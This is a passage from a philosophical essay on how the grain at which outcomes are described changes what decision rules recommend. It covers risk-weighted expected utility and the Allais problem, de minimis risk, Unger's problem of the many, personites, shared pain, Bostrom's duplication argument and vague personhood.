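where u_r is the utility of the part the person considers, u_u is the utility of the rest, and k is a constant for which 1 + k × u_u is always positive. We can rewrite the right-hand side as u_u + (1 + k × u_u) × u_r. So whatever happens in the neglected part can stretch or shrink all the gaps between the considered outcomes by the same factor, but it can't reverse any of them. If k is 0, utility is a plain sum and the independence condition isn't needed.

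Jones fails this test because he would prefer the convertible if he were taking a warm holiday and the sedan if he were taking none, so he can't safely leave the holiday out. The website that maximises revenue and engagement also fails, even though its designer's utility is a plain sum, because raising the included attributes uses up resources that the omitted ones need. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a small world that violates them may still lead to the right choice.

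Some writers accept that more detail can change a decision. On Savage's ideal, a person's coarse judgements already reflect everything left implicit, so spelling out the details can't change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) treats such changes of choice as "a fact of life" and recommends enlarging the small world as deliberation continues. Someone who deliberates this way might commit to one act when more thought would have favoured another, and doing both might guarantee a loss. The paper's reply is that nobody who had committed to the first act would go on to perform the second as well. This account is realistic about how people think, but it leaves open when they should stop deliberating.

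### Risk-weighted expected utility

So far, any change of ranking has come from using the wrong coarse values. Some decision rules give different rankings at different grains even when the coarse values come from the rule's own averaging. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), is the best-studied example. Buchak thinks that a rational person can care about how spread out the possible outcomes are, as well as about their average. To apply her formula, one lists the utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ:

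REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ is the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's main example is r(p) = p², which makes a person risk-averse because it gives possible improvements less weight.

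With this choice of r, the formula gives the average of the worse result when someone plays the gamble twice, because if p is the probability of getting at least u₂ in one play, then p² is the probability of getting at least u₂ in both plays.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show how the grain matters with a gamble that has utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/3. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

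0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Now merge the two lower outcomes. Within the merged cell, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the cell's own risk-weighted value is (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The coarser gamble has a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, which gives

1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9

Expected utility is 1 in both cases, because the merged cell is worth 1/2 and 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. But someone who follows Buchak's rule and is offered a guaranteed 1/2 instead would take the gamble under the fine description and refuse it under the coarse one.

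No single value for the merged cell would fix this in every gamble, because the correct value depends on what else could happen. A value of 3/8 would give the right total in this gamble, but the right value would be 1/4 if 0 and 1 were the only possible outcomes.

Merging equally good outcomes doesn't change the result, though, because the gap between them is zero and adds nothing to the sum. If a partition passes the value test, a macro-utility V and its induced micro-utility U give the same risk-weighted expected utility. The grain affects the result only when a cell mixes better and worse outcomes.

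### The Allais problem at two grains

Much of the appeal of Buchak's theory comes from a problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953. The table lists the chances of each prize in four gambles. The utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million | Expected utility | REU, small world | REU, grand world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
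| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. No assignment of utilities makes this combination consistent with expected utility theory, because going from A to B and going from D to C both exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² allows both preferences, as the small-world column shows.

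But a person who receives a million dollars can still fall ill, get sued or lose everything in a crash. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a range of ways the person's life could go. They assume that the utility of these lives follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the prize's utility with a standard deviation of 0.2. Gamble A becomes a single bell curve around 1, and B becomes a mixture of three. In this grand-world model, B beats A and C still beats D, so the rule now ranks the gambles as expected utility does.

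Imagining two plays of each gamble explains the reversal. Two plays of A give two lives from the same bell curve, and the worse of them is on average 0.113 below the centre. Two plays of B have only about a 0.8 probability of yielding the same prize. When the prizes differ, the worse life is almost always the one with the smaller prize, so the spread around each prize hardly matters. The extra uncertainty therefore lowers the value of A by 0.113 and of B by only about 0.09. The difference is more than twice A's small-world lead of 0.0099.

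Thoma and Weisberg consider a standard deviation of 0.2 generous to Buchak. It implies a chance of only about one in 3.5 million that life without the prize will go as well as one would expect it to go with the million. Larger values, up to 1, increase B's lead. With smaller values, the usual preferences can return if the exponent in r(p) = pˣ is right:

| Standard deviation | Exponents x that give both A over B and C over D |
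|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.05 to almost 2.9 |
| 0.15 | Some range between 2.2 and 2.7 |
| 0.19 | Some range between 2.5 and 2.6 |
| 0.20 | None found from 1 to 10 |

With a standard deviation of 0.2, raising the exponent eventually puts A above B, but by then D has overtaken C. A standard deviation of 0.1 allows a wider range of exponents to rank A above B and C above D, but it implies a chance of less than one in 10²² that an ordinary life will go as well as one would expect with the million. The exponents required are also high. If utility rises in proportion to money, someone with an exponent of 2 turns down a coin toss to win $299 or lose $100, and someone with an exponent of 3 turns it down even if the win is $699. Such people are presumably rare, while the Allais preferences are common.

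A defender of Buchak's theory could object that wealth protects people against misfortune, so the spread should be narrower for larger prizes. Thoma and Weisberg tried standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes, and with an exponent of 2, B still ranked above A. They searched more widely and found some combinations that restore the usual preferences, but only with exponents from 2.1 to 2.7 and very particular spreads. They also doubt that these combinations would vindicate the theory, since people choose A because the million is guaranteed, not because a million dollars makes the rest of life more predictable.

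Thoma and Weisberg don't claim to have proved that Buchak's theory can't handle the Allais problem. Other shapes of r, or other models of how life might go, could do better. But their result suggests that the small-world calculation is weak support for the theory, because small changes in what counts as an outcome can reverse the calculation's conclusion.

### Who decides where outcomes end

Buchak's defenders could go back to the small world and say that people see the million as a guaranteed gain. Buchak doesn't allow this, because she applies the rule only to final outcomes, whose value to the person doesn't depend on further assumptions about the world. Thoma and Weisberg give two reasons for describing outcomes this finely. First, value is located in fine-grained outcomes, and decision theory is about how best to achieve what we value. Second, a description should include any detail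 that might change the decision.

By contrast, Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that although possibilities are endless, nobody can evaluate risks without stopping somewhere. The outcomes at which a person stops are terminal for that person. They are "black boxes" whose undescribed contents do not affect the evaluation. On this view, the agent chooses the level at which to assign value, and a follower of Buchak's rule may treat the million as a sure thing.

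Thoma and Weisberg reply that this makes the rule's recommendations highly sensitive to framing. Someone who treats a million dollars as terminal in the Allais problem will want to know about interest rates when deciding where to keep it, and about any illness that might stop them enjoying it. McClennen would have to say that the level at which this person assigns ultimate value changes from one choice to the next. Thoma and Weisberg suspect most decision theorists won't accept that.

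The reply is convincing for money, which people want mainly for what it brings. It has less force against someone who uses the same level of description in every choice. A person who cares only about how many people are alive and well can leave the box closed, because everything inside it is equally good. Buchak's requirement doesn't force this person to describe outcomes particle by particle either, because final outcomes need to specify everything the person cares about, and a macrostate can do that. The disagreement with McClennen therefore matters only when the contents of a box differ in value, and then someone who would care about the contents on seeing them has a good reason to look.

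Describing every choice that finely would take too long, so even followers of Buchak need some small worlds. Thoma and Weisberg point out that these followers would do better to use ordinary expected utility there. Buchak notes that, on some plausible assumptions, her rule and expected utility recommend much the same choices in the grand world. Expected utility gives the same answer at both grains, so using it in a small world should come close to what Buchak's rule recommends in the grand world, while using her own rule in a small world can give a very different answer.

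### Ignoring small probabilities

Some rules are sensitive to the grain even when every outcome in a cell is equally good. People deciding whether to drive to the shops rarely consider the chance of a fatal accident. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) examines a rule that makes this habit precise. Under the rule, one drops every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. This helps when, for example, a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. Even if the chance that he can do it is one in a billion, several billion deaths could dominate an ordinary expected utility calculation.

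Smith shows that if we ignore outcomes below a probability threshold, our choices can depend on how we divide outcomes. Suppose one in 10,000 houses like yours has asbestos in its walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown. The two kinds are equally harmful. You want to drill a hole to hang a painting, and you ignore any outcome less likely than one in 15,000. If you list blue dust and brown dust separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000, so you ignore both and drill. If you list "asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is one in 10,000, so you have to count it and may decide not to drill.

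The four-particle box makes the comparison easy to check. Suppose that all 16 microstates are equally likely and the threshold is 1 in 10. A bet pays £1, unless all four particles are in the same half, in which case it costs £100. Each of these partitions passes the value test:

| Partition | Outcomes ignored | Value of the bet under the rule | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one half, or not | None | −£11.63 | −£11.63 |
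| Number on the left | 0 and 4 | £1 | −£11.63 |
| All 16 microstates | All 16 | Undefined | −£11.63 |

A macro-utility and its induced micro-utility always give each option the same expected utility, but here they lead to different choices. For someone who ignores small probabilities, assigning utility to macrostates instead of microstates can therefore change which option they choose.

Smith points out that the rule breaks down if we always use the more detailed description on the grounds that it is closer to Savage's grand world. One could distinguish millions of outcomes of drilling by the exact amount and chemical composition of the dust, and each would fall below the threshold. The rule would then have no outcomes left to average and would give no answer. Another version ignores an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome. This version always gives an answer, but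 if a fine description makes all the outcomes about equally likely, it ignores none of them and is the same as ordinary expected utility.

A better fix might be to merge all equally good outcomes before applying the threshold. This gives one partition for each utility function and correctly counts the asbestos as a single risk. But if brown dust were very slightly more harmful than blue, the two would again be separate outcomes, and both would fall below the threshold and be ignored. Making one kind of asbestos worse could then make drilling acceptable.

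Smith's own solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes rather than merely improbable ones. A fatal accident on a short drive is abnormal because it would require something to go badly wrong, such as the brakes failing. In a random lottery draw, by contrast, every ticket is an equally normal result, however many there are. If a merged outcome is only as abnormal as its most normal part, then merging outcomes that are abnormal enough to ignore produces another that can be ignored. All 16 microstates of the box seem equally normal, so someone following this approach would ignore none of them and refuse the bet at every grain.

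## How the number of persons and experiences depends on the grain

Many ethical theories value a world by adding up the welfare of its subjects, the beings that have experiences. Such a theory needs a way to count subjects before it can give a value to "ten people are alive and well". A partition groups possible states of the whole world, but counting subjects also requires dividing the matter of a single world into separate things. The many ways of dividing it can lead to very different totals.

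### Unger's many candidates

Peter Unger introduced the problem of the many in 1980 with the example of a cloud. A cloud is a mass of droplets that thins out gradually, though it can look sharply bounded from the ground. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger describes two sets of droplets that differ only in that one includes a particular droplet on the far left and the other instead includes a particular droplet on the far right. The sets are the same size, so neither is a better candidate for being the cloud. If both are clouds, so are millions of other sets.

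People have unclear edges too, since some skin cells are neither clearly attached nor clearly shed. If a person has 50 such cells, and each can be counted as part of the person or not, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, candidates for being that person. You would also still be conscious without any one of the cells well inside your body, so everything in you except that cell seems as good a candidate for a subject as the whole of you.

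Unger isn't much troubled by the idea that he has billions of overlapping bodies, all digesting the same piece of chocolate, because that seems mostly a matter of how one chooses to talk. But he finds it incredible that billions of subjects are tasting the chocolate, each under the illusion of being the only one. He therefore recommends taking dualism more seriously. If each person is a non-physical mind, billions of overlapping brains could jointly support a single mind. A materialist could also suppose that there is only one mind, but would have to explain why only one of many equally good candidates has it.

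The problem is worse for anyone who adds up welfare. A slightly larger person with 60 borderline cells has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many candidates as the person with 50. If every candidate is a subject whose welfare counts, the larger person's headache is over a thousand times as bad as the same headache in the smaller person.

### Counting the candidates as one

Unger's original answer was that clouds don't exist and, by the same reasoning, neither do people. There would then be no people whose welfare an additive theory could add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* describes several less drastic replies.

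David Lewis suggested that people ordinarily count by "almost-identity". On this view, "there is one cloud" means that there is a cloud and that all clouds are almost identical with it. This works for bodies that differ by a few skin cells, but not for a house with an attached garage. The house with the garage and the house without it differ quite a lot in size, yet the owner has only one house. Lewis also suggested counting only things that don't overlap, which handles the garage but would count conjoined twins as one person if their bodies overlapped. C. S. Sutton proposes counting overlapping things separately if they play very different functional roles, which could count the twins as two people.

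A different reply treats "cloud" as vague. There are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and each selects exactly one candidate. "There is exactly one cloud" is therefore true on all of them, even though no particular set of droplets is definitely the cloud. Treating "person" the same way lets an additive theory count each person once. Critics object that this reply assumes there is only one cloud instead of explaining why. Defenders answer that the meaning of "cloud" rules out two clouds overlapping almost completely.

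The same may be true of "person", but how we use a word can't determine how many things are in pain. These replies explain why people say there is one person in the chair, but they leave Unger's question about experience largely unanswered.

### Personites

Mark Johnston found a similar problem in the way lives extend through time. According to what *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) calls worm theory, people have different parts at different times, just as they have different parts in different places. A person is a long series of these parts, called person-stages. A personite is a shorter continuous series within the same life, such as the one from your birth until yesterday.

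Johnston argues that if persons have moral status, meaning roughly that their interests count morally, then personites do too. Suppose Tweedledee lives a few years longer than Tweedle, but their lives are otherwise exactly alike. Part of Tweedledee's life is then a perfect duplicate of Tweedle's whole life. Tweedle is a person and has moral status. If moral status depends only on what a thing is like in itself, that part of Tweedledee has it too.

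This would make ordinary prudence look immoral. In one of Johnston's examples, Mark spends a gruelling month learning Hungarian and then enjoys a summer in Budapest. Many of his personites suffer through the course and cease to exist before the trip. Punishing a criminal also punishes personites that began after the crime. Eklund (2019), in *The existence of personites*, argues that we can't justify such punishment by saying that personites want whatever the person wants and so consent to the hardship. That reply also fails when the benefit comes first. If someone lives recklessly when young and suffers for it in old age, the personites that begin in old age never consented to the recklessness.

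Adding up welfare gives strange results here as well. Suppose time comes in whole years and every run of consecutive years in a life counts as a subject. In a life of n years, year k belongs to k × (n − k + 1) runs. A headache in the tenth year belongs to 710 subjects if the person lives to 80 but only 110 if the person dies at 20, so it is more than six times as bad in the longer life. If time is continuous, every headache has uncountably many subjects. As Johnston points out, benefiting one person then benefits as many subjects as benefiting a million people.

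### Counting only the maximal candidate

Counting only the maximal candidate would exclude both a personite, which is part of a longer series of the same kind, and a person minus one cell, which is part of a larger body of the same kind. Lewis defined persons this way, as series of psychologically continuous stages that aren't part of any longer such series.

Johnston objects that whether something is maximal depends on what happens outside it. The series of your stages up to tonight is a person with moral status if you die tonight, but has no moral status if you live.

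Kowalczyk replies that the same reasoning would imply that an ordinary cat contains many cats. All of Tibbles the cat except its tail exactly matches Tib, a tailless cat. If exact duplicates always shared features such as being a cat, that part of Tibbles would be a cat too, as would the parts that leave out only a whisker or a paw. Kowalczyk therefore restricts the principle so that a duplicate of a cat must also be a cat unless it is part of a larger cat. The same restriction blocks the inference that personites have moral status. Kowalczyk isn't sure that this is the right restriction. Being a lightweight cat seems to depend only on the cat itself, but a light part of a heavy cat isn't part of a larger lightweight cat, so the restricted principle would count that part as a lightweight cat.

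This restriction allows a part to lack moral status but doesn't require it to. The difference matters for Johnston's imaginary Twenty-Oners, creatures with 21 layers that each have a separate conscious life. Under a strict rule that only the largest candidate counts, the suffering of the inner layers wouldn't matter, whereas Kowalczyk's principle allows for other evidence that a layer is a subject. Integrated information theory also counts only one of several overlapping systems as conscious, but the criterion is integrated information rather than size. The case for maximality is fairly good for a single body or life, but maximality can't be the whole answer if minds can contain other minds.

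Other replies give different reasons to discount personites. One is that persons are more natural than personites, but Eklund argues that what is privileged in metaphysics need not be privileged in ethics. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, accepts that Johnston's arguments work against worm theory, but argues that they fail if people are stages rather than series of stages. Kowalczyk responds that the series still exist on this theory and can still raise the problem when people talk about whole lives.

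Kowalczyk also tries doing ethics without privileged units. On this approach, a later benefit compensates for an earlier burden if the stages that receive them are psychologically connected. The stages of Mark that learn Hungarian are connected to those that enjoy Budapest, so the trip makes up for the effort, whichever series one considers. But if the strength of the connection matters, some prudent choices become doubtful. Suppose someone works hard in his twenties and can take one month of holiday at 35 or two months at 45, but his personality changes greatly at 40. The shorter holiday might then be better compensation. Kowalczyk adds that even without personites, it is unclear why it should matter morally whether a burden and its compensation fall within one person's life.

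### Two subjects with one pain

An additive theory can count experiences instead of candidates. If a person and 10¹⁵ overlapping candidates all have the same headache, there is still only one headache. In 2024, the philosophers Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo called this approach state-counting. The alternative, subject-counting, counts a shared experience once for each subject who has it. The two differ only if several subjects can share a single experience, rather than having separate experiences that feel alike.

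Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, may be a real case of shared experience. A bridge of tissue seems to carry sensory information between their brains. Their family found that when Krista ate ketchup, which Tatiana dislikes, Tatiana would try to scrape the taste off her tongue even though she wasn't eating any. The twins may share one taste experience, or Krista's eating may cause two similar experiences, one in each twin. Roelofs and Sebo accept that many apparent cases of sharing may instead involve separate but similar experiences.

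Suppose two subjects share a pain of −10, a third has a separate pain of −15, and a doctor has enough medicine to relieve only one of the pains.

| Rule | Value of the shared pain | Value of the separate pain | Pain to relieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-counting | −20 | −15 | Shared |
| State-counting | −10 | −15 | Separate |

Roelofs and Sebo think intuition supports different rules depending on how much the subjects share. If you and a friend shared only the sensations of one hand, and someone hit it with a hammer, two people would be in severe pain. It would seem unfair to give you both less medicine because a single sensation underlies both pains. But if every person is a cloud of overlapping subjects, hitting a large person's hand doesn't seem worse than hitting a small person's just because the large person's cloud contains more subjects. Subjects who overlap only slightly have largely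 separate mental lives, while those who overlap almost totally have little that they don't share.

Hive minds, in which a larger mind consists of smaller ones and shares some of their experiences, could fall anywhere between these extremes. Octopuses have something like a small brain in each arm as well as a central one, and ant colonies behave in some ways like single organisms, though it is speculative whether either is a hive mind. Future technology might link human brains or conscious machines into hive minds.

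### How much of the pain is shared

Roelofs and Sebo accept state-counting but try to preserve the intuition about the hammer. They propose that how good or bad an experience is depends largely on its place in the subject's wider mental life, a view they call holism. The ketchup taste contributes to a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana, but it isn't good or bad in itself. The twins don't share those larger experiences. Similarly, you and your friend might share the sensation of the hammer but each have your own distress, fear and frustrated wish not to be hit.

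We can apply this to the shared pain of −10. Suppose that a units of its badness belong to the shared sensation and the other 10 − a belong to each subject's own reaction. State-counting includes the sensation once and both reactions:

Total badness = a + 2 × (10 − a) = 20 − a

| Badness of the shared sensation (a) | Badness of each subject's own reaction | Total | Pain to relieve |
|---|---|---|---|
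| 0 | 10 | 20 | Shared |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | Shared |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Either |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | Separate |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Separate |

Strong holism, on which no sensation is bad in itself, corresponds to the top row and agrees with subject-counting. Weaker versions correspond to lower rows. If the subjects also share their reactions, as Unger's candidates would, everything counts once and the total is 10, however many subjects there are.

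Holism also helps answer an objection by the philosopher A. Javier-Castellanos, who argues that pains are bad only because they are bad for someone, so we should count sufferers instead of pains. If most of the badness lies in each subject's response, counting states already takes account of the sufferers.

However, the solution depends on a claim about psychology, and Roelofs and Sebo acknowledge that evidence of a self-contained brain mechanism for unpleasantness would undermine it. The doctor would also have to know whether a is above or below 5, and nobody has a way to measure that.

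Some cases remain unclear even with holism. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, each hand can respond to different information. In an example of Unger's, based on real experiments, a patient feels a cube with one hand and a sphere with the other, and each hand writes down only the shape it felt. If there are two subjects here, they share or synchronise so much that holism gives no clear count. In another difficult case, which Roelofs and Sebo leave open, two people each need a painful operation, and doctors could temporarily fuse their minds into one stream of experience. State-counting suggests that this would halve the suffering.

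### When one experience becomes two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks the related question of whether two separate brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences that feel exactly alike or only one experience. He calls the first thesis Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering. In an infinite universe, chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification every possible pain would already exist and nothing anyone did could cause another. Duplication avoids this conclusion, although the total pain in an infinite universe may still be infinite whatever anyone does.

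Bostrom then looks for when one experience becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one made of copper wires. He first pictures a plane running along the middle of each wire, which no current happens to cross. Next, he puts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was. Finally, he pulls the two halves of every wire apart and does the same with the other components, which leaves two computers running the same program.

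Bostrom concludes that the insulation creates the second experience, because imagining a plane can't create a mind and the final step only moves two systems that already work independently. Before the insulation goes in, current blocked in one half of a wire would cross into the other half, whereas afterwards each half would respond on its own. The number of experiences therefore depends both on what the parts actually do and on what they would do in other circumstances.

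Bostrom's test also suggests an answer to Unger. A person and that person minus one cell can't process different information independently, just as the two halves of an uninsulated wire can't. So by this test there is one experience rather than billions, though the test doesn't determine which candidate has it.

If someone adds the insulation gradually, the result depends on how they do it. If they insulate one component at a time, the first few separated pieces are too simple to support any experience. Once a separated piece is large enough to have produced part of the experience by itself, that part exists twice. So half the experience might be fully duplicated while the other half isn't duplicated at all.

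Alternatively, someone could insulate every component at once with a leaky material that lets each signal through with some probability. The material might, by luck, block every signal during a whole run of the program. To decide how many experiences this produces, Bostrom considers a single computer with unreliable parts. If each part gives the correct output with probability 0.99, the chance of 1,000 correct outputs in a row is about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom thinks a run with perfectly reliable parts would produce one experience, while a lucky run with completely random parts would only mimic the program and produce none. He finds it implausible that experience appears suddenly at some exact level of reliability between these extremes.

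He therefore proposes that the quantity of experience can be a fraction, such as 0.85 or 1.78. The pain would feel exactly the same to the subject at any quantity, but a smaller quantity would mean less pain, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two people suffer identically. If a leaky computer had 1.78 pains of −10, the total would be −17.8, and relieving it would be more urgent than relieving a separate pain of −15. If the quantity were below 1.5, the separate pain would be more urgent to relieve.

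Bostrom's argument makes a sharp threshold look arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that there can be fractional numbers of experiences. He mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether there are one or two experiences. It would then also be indeterminate which pain is more urgent.

### What a fixed partition settles

Someone who has chosen a partition and a macro-utility V doesn't need to select one of Unger's candidates. If the partition distinguishes worlds only by how many people are alive and how well they are doing, V assigns one number to the whole world, regardless of which borderline skin cells belong to whom. This removes the practical problem for anyone who already counts one person per body. But someone who believes that every candidate suffers would say that the partition fails the value test, because it merges worlds that contain different numbers of subjects.

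Personites don't cause a problem if V just adds up how good each moment is, since the total is the same however one groups the moments into lives. But many people think V should also depend on how welfare is distributed between lives, or on whether those who bear burdens are compensated. They need a reason to treat whole lives as the units, which describing the macrostates in terms of persons doesn't provide.

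The choice of partition can settle the dispute about shared pain without anyone noticing. Suppose the cells record only how many subjects feel each intensity of pain. Two subjects who share a pain of −10 then fall in the same cell as two subjects with separate pains of −10. Subject-counting assigns −20 to both cases, but state-counting assigns −10 to the first and −20 to the second, so no V on this partition can express state-counting. If a finer partition also records which pains are shared, V can express either rule, but the partition doesn't determine which.

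The same currents flow through the wires of Bostrom's computer just before and just after the insulation goes in. A partition based only on actual activity would therefore put the two situations in one cell, even though Bostrom thinks there is one experience before and two after. To separate them, the partition has to record how the parts would respond if something blocked the current. Anyone who accepts fractional quantities of experience also needs it to record how much the insulation leaks.

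## Macrostates with vague boundaries

A partition that counts people must assign every microstate a definite number of people. But the word "person", like "alive" and "in pain", seems to be vague, which in philosophy means that it has borderline cases. The problem of the many arises because a person's edges are unclear, but it can also be unclear whether there is a person at all.

### A whole life and a single particle

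Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, imagines a zygote that develops in an artificial incubator into a child who can survive unaided. At some stage we start to give the developing human a higher moral status than a cat. It is hard to believe that this status arrives in a particular millisecond, or when one particular strand of protein binds to another. But denying it leads to trouble:

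1. It is permissible to terminate the single-celled zygote rather than a cat.
2. If this is permissible at one moment, it is still permissible a millisecond later.
3. The zygote develops continuously into a three-year-old.
4. So it is permissible to terminate a three-year-old rather than a cat.

This is a sorites argument, which needs a series whose neighbouring members differ only slightly and a word that applies at one end but not at the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, these small differences are supposed to guarantee that if the word applies to one neighbour, it applies to the other.

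A partition blocks the argument by making the second premise false in at least one case. Suppose that V is 0 if the incubator contains no person and 1 if it contains one. The child's development can be represented as a series of microstates, each differing from the last by a slight movement of one particle. The induced micro-utility U is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, and it takes no other values. So at some step, moving one particle slightly must change U from 0 to 1, which is the full value assigned to a person's life.

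Jumps like this aren't always objectionable. In the four-particle box, a bet that at least three particles are on the left pays a pound more when LLRR becomes LLLR, which is fine because the terms of the bet set the threshold at three. We have no comparable rule for where to draw the line for persons.

Using more cells would make the jumps in V smaller. V could rise evenly from 0 to 1 over the roughly 100 billion milliseconds between conception and the third birthday, with each millisecond adding about a hundred-billionth of a life. But V would then depend on how developed someone is rather than on whether a person exists.

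The jump also matters less in practice. Nobody knows the exact microstate in the incubator, so the probability that the line has been crossed rises gradually, and so does the expected value. It is harder to say where the line is and why crossing it should matter so much.

### Staircases

Similar jumps appear when an agent carries a utility function over from a coarse theory to a finer one. Suppose an agent wants to get as far to the right as possible on a line. It believes the line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position at its number. It then discovers that the line has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten inside each of the old ones. If every new position takes the value of the old position that contains it, moving from 10 to 19 gains nothing and moving from 19 to 20 gains a full unit, even though the original goal gave the agent no reason to care about multiples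 of ten.

One remedy is to use a smoother function whose average over each group of ten positions equals the old value. The straight line (x − 4.5)/10 meets this condition. Many other functions do too, so the agent needs further preferences to choose among them, such as a preference for smooth or simple functions.

Smoothing also changes what the agent values. Position 10 is now worth 0.55 and position 19 is worth 1.45, so positions in the same cell of the old partition no longer have equal utility. This is an improvement if the agent wants to go right, but a mistake if the old cells were rooms and the agent cared only about which room it was in.

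De Blanc's map between theories is probabilistic, so it can smooth out the steps, though the map that best matches the two theories may not always do so. For example, position 14 could map to old position 1 with probability 0.6 and to old position 2 with probability 0.4, which makes it worth 1.4. If the probabilities shift gradually in this way, the value rises smoothly up to position 90. After that there is no higher old position to mix in, so the last ten positions are all worth 9.

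A map of this kind would assign a being on the borderline of personhood partly to "person" and partly to "no person". How to interpret this partial assignment depends on what vagueness is.

### A being with 45 features

Suppose that being a person depends on how many of 100 relevant features a being has, and that the admissible thresholds are 40, 50 and 60. A rescuer can either save a being with 45 of these features or secure some other good worth 0.5. Saving a person is worth 1, and saving something that isn't a person is worth 0. The table shows the results of four treatments of vagueness, with equal weight on each threshold where weights are needed.

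| Treatment | Value of saving the being | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold is correct, but nobody knows which | 1/3 (expected value) | The alternative |
| Personhood comes in degrees | 1/3 | The alternative |
| A ranking holds only if every admissible threshold gives it (supervaluation) | 1 with a threshold of 40, otherwise 0 | No ranking |
| Value is itself indeterminate | No fact about whether it is 1 or 0 | No fact about which is better |

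Epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, is the view that vague words have sharp but unknown boundaries. If it is right, the rescuer's uncertainty is like any other. The being is a person only if the threshold is 40, so saving it has an expected value of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. The choice depends on the probabilities given to the thresholds, because the rescuer should save the being if the probability of the lowest threshold is above one half.

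Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, points out that this calculation treats the uncertainty as factual, like uncertainty about what a button does. Williams thinks that if the rescuer is instead uncertain about what is valuable, that uncertainty shouldn't enter the calculation. Saving the being would then be worth either 1 or 0, and the rescuer couldn't know whether it was better than the alternative. He leans towards the factual reading of epistemicism but knows of no compelling argument for it.

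Another worry is that sharp lines make moral differences look less important. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, considers how many milliseconds of pleasure would compensate someone for a broken toe. According to epistemicism, there is an exact minimum, and one millisecond less would make breaking the toe wrong. If so little separates a permissible act from a wrong one, perhaps the difference between them matters less than we thought. Dougherty adds that facts nobody can know can't guide anyone's actions. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* argues that several recent objections to epistemicism fail. The expected-value approach helps with guidance, since the rescuer needs only probabilities, but it doesn't answer the worry about importance. That worry threatens the explanation claim, because if a 50th feature can turn something worthless into something worth a whole life, it is hard to see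 how being a person explains so much value.

In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams (2013) defines a statement's degree of truth as the fraction of its admissible precise readings that are true. "This being is a person" is true under one of three thresholds, so its degree of truth is 1/3. Weighting the value of a person by this degree gives 1/3 again.

The number is the same as before, but it is no longer an average over possibilities, which matters to anyone who cares about risk. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², a one-in-three chance of saving a person is worth (1/3)² = 1/9, but a being that is definitely a person to degree 1/3 is worth 1/3. If the alternative were worth 0.2, a follower of this rule would choose it under epistemicism but save the being if personhood came in degrees.

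Degrees make the jumps smaller but don't remove them. In this example, the value rises by a third of a life at 40, 50 and 60 features. If every whole number from 40 to 60 were an admissible threshold, each step would be 1/21 and the being would be worth 6/21, or about 0.29. There would still be a sharp line between 39 features, which add no value, and 40. It seems just as arbitrary to say exactly where borderline cases begin as to say exactly where persons begin, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

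1/3 may also be the wrong kind of answer. If being a person is what matters, every admissible threshold makes the being worth either 1 or 0, never 1/3. An epistemicist can call 1/3 an estimate, but someone who believes in degrees has to say it is the being's actual value.

### When admissible boundaries disagree

Supervaluation avoids giving the being a value that no threshold supports. With a threshold of 40, saving it is better than the alternative. With 50 or 60, it is worse. So neither option ranks above the other, and they aren't equally good either, because a slight improvement to one of them would break a tie. Here it makes no difference:

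| Value of the alternative | Expected value or degrees | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Save the being | No ranking |
| 0.5 | Choose the alternative | No ranking |
| 0.9 | Choose the alternative | No ranking |
| 1.1 | Choose the alternative | Choose the alternative |

Some ordinary moral choices have this structure. In an example Williams discusses, someone can give to a charity for homeless people or one for the arts, and can't say which would do more good. Adding a penny to one donation doesn't settle the matter, though it would if the two original donations would do exactly equal good.

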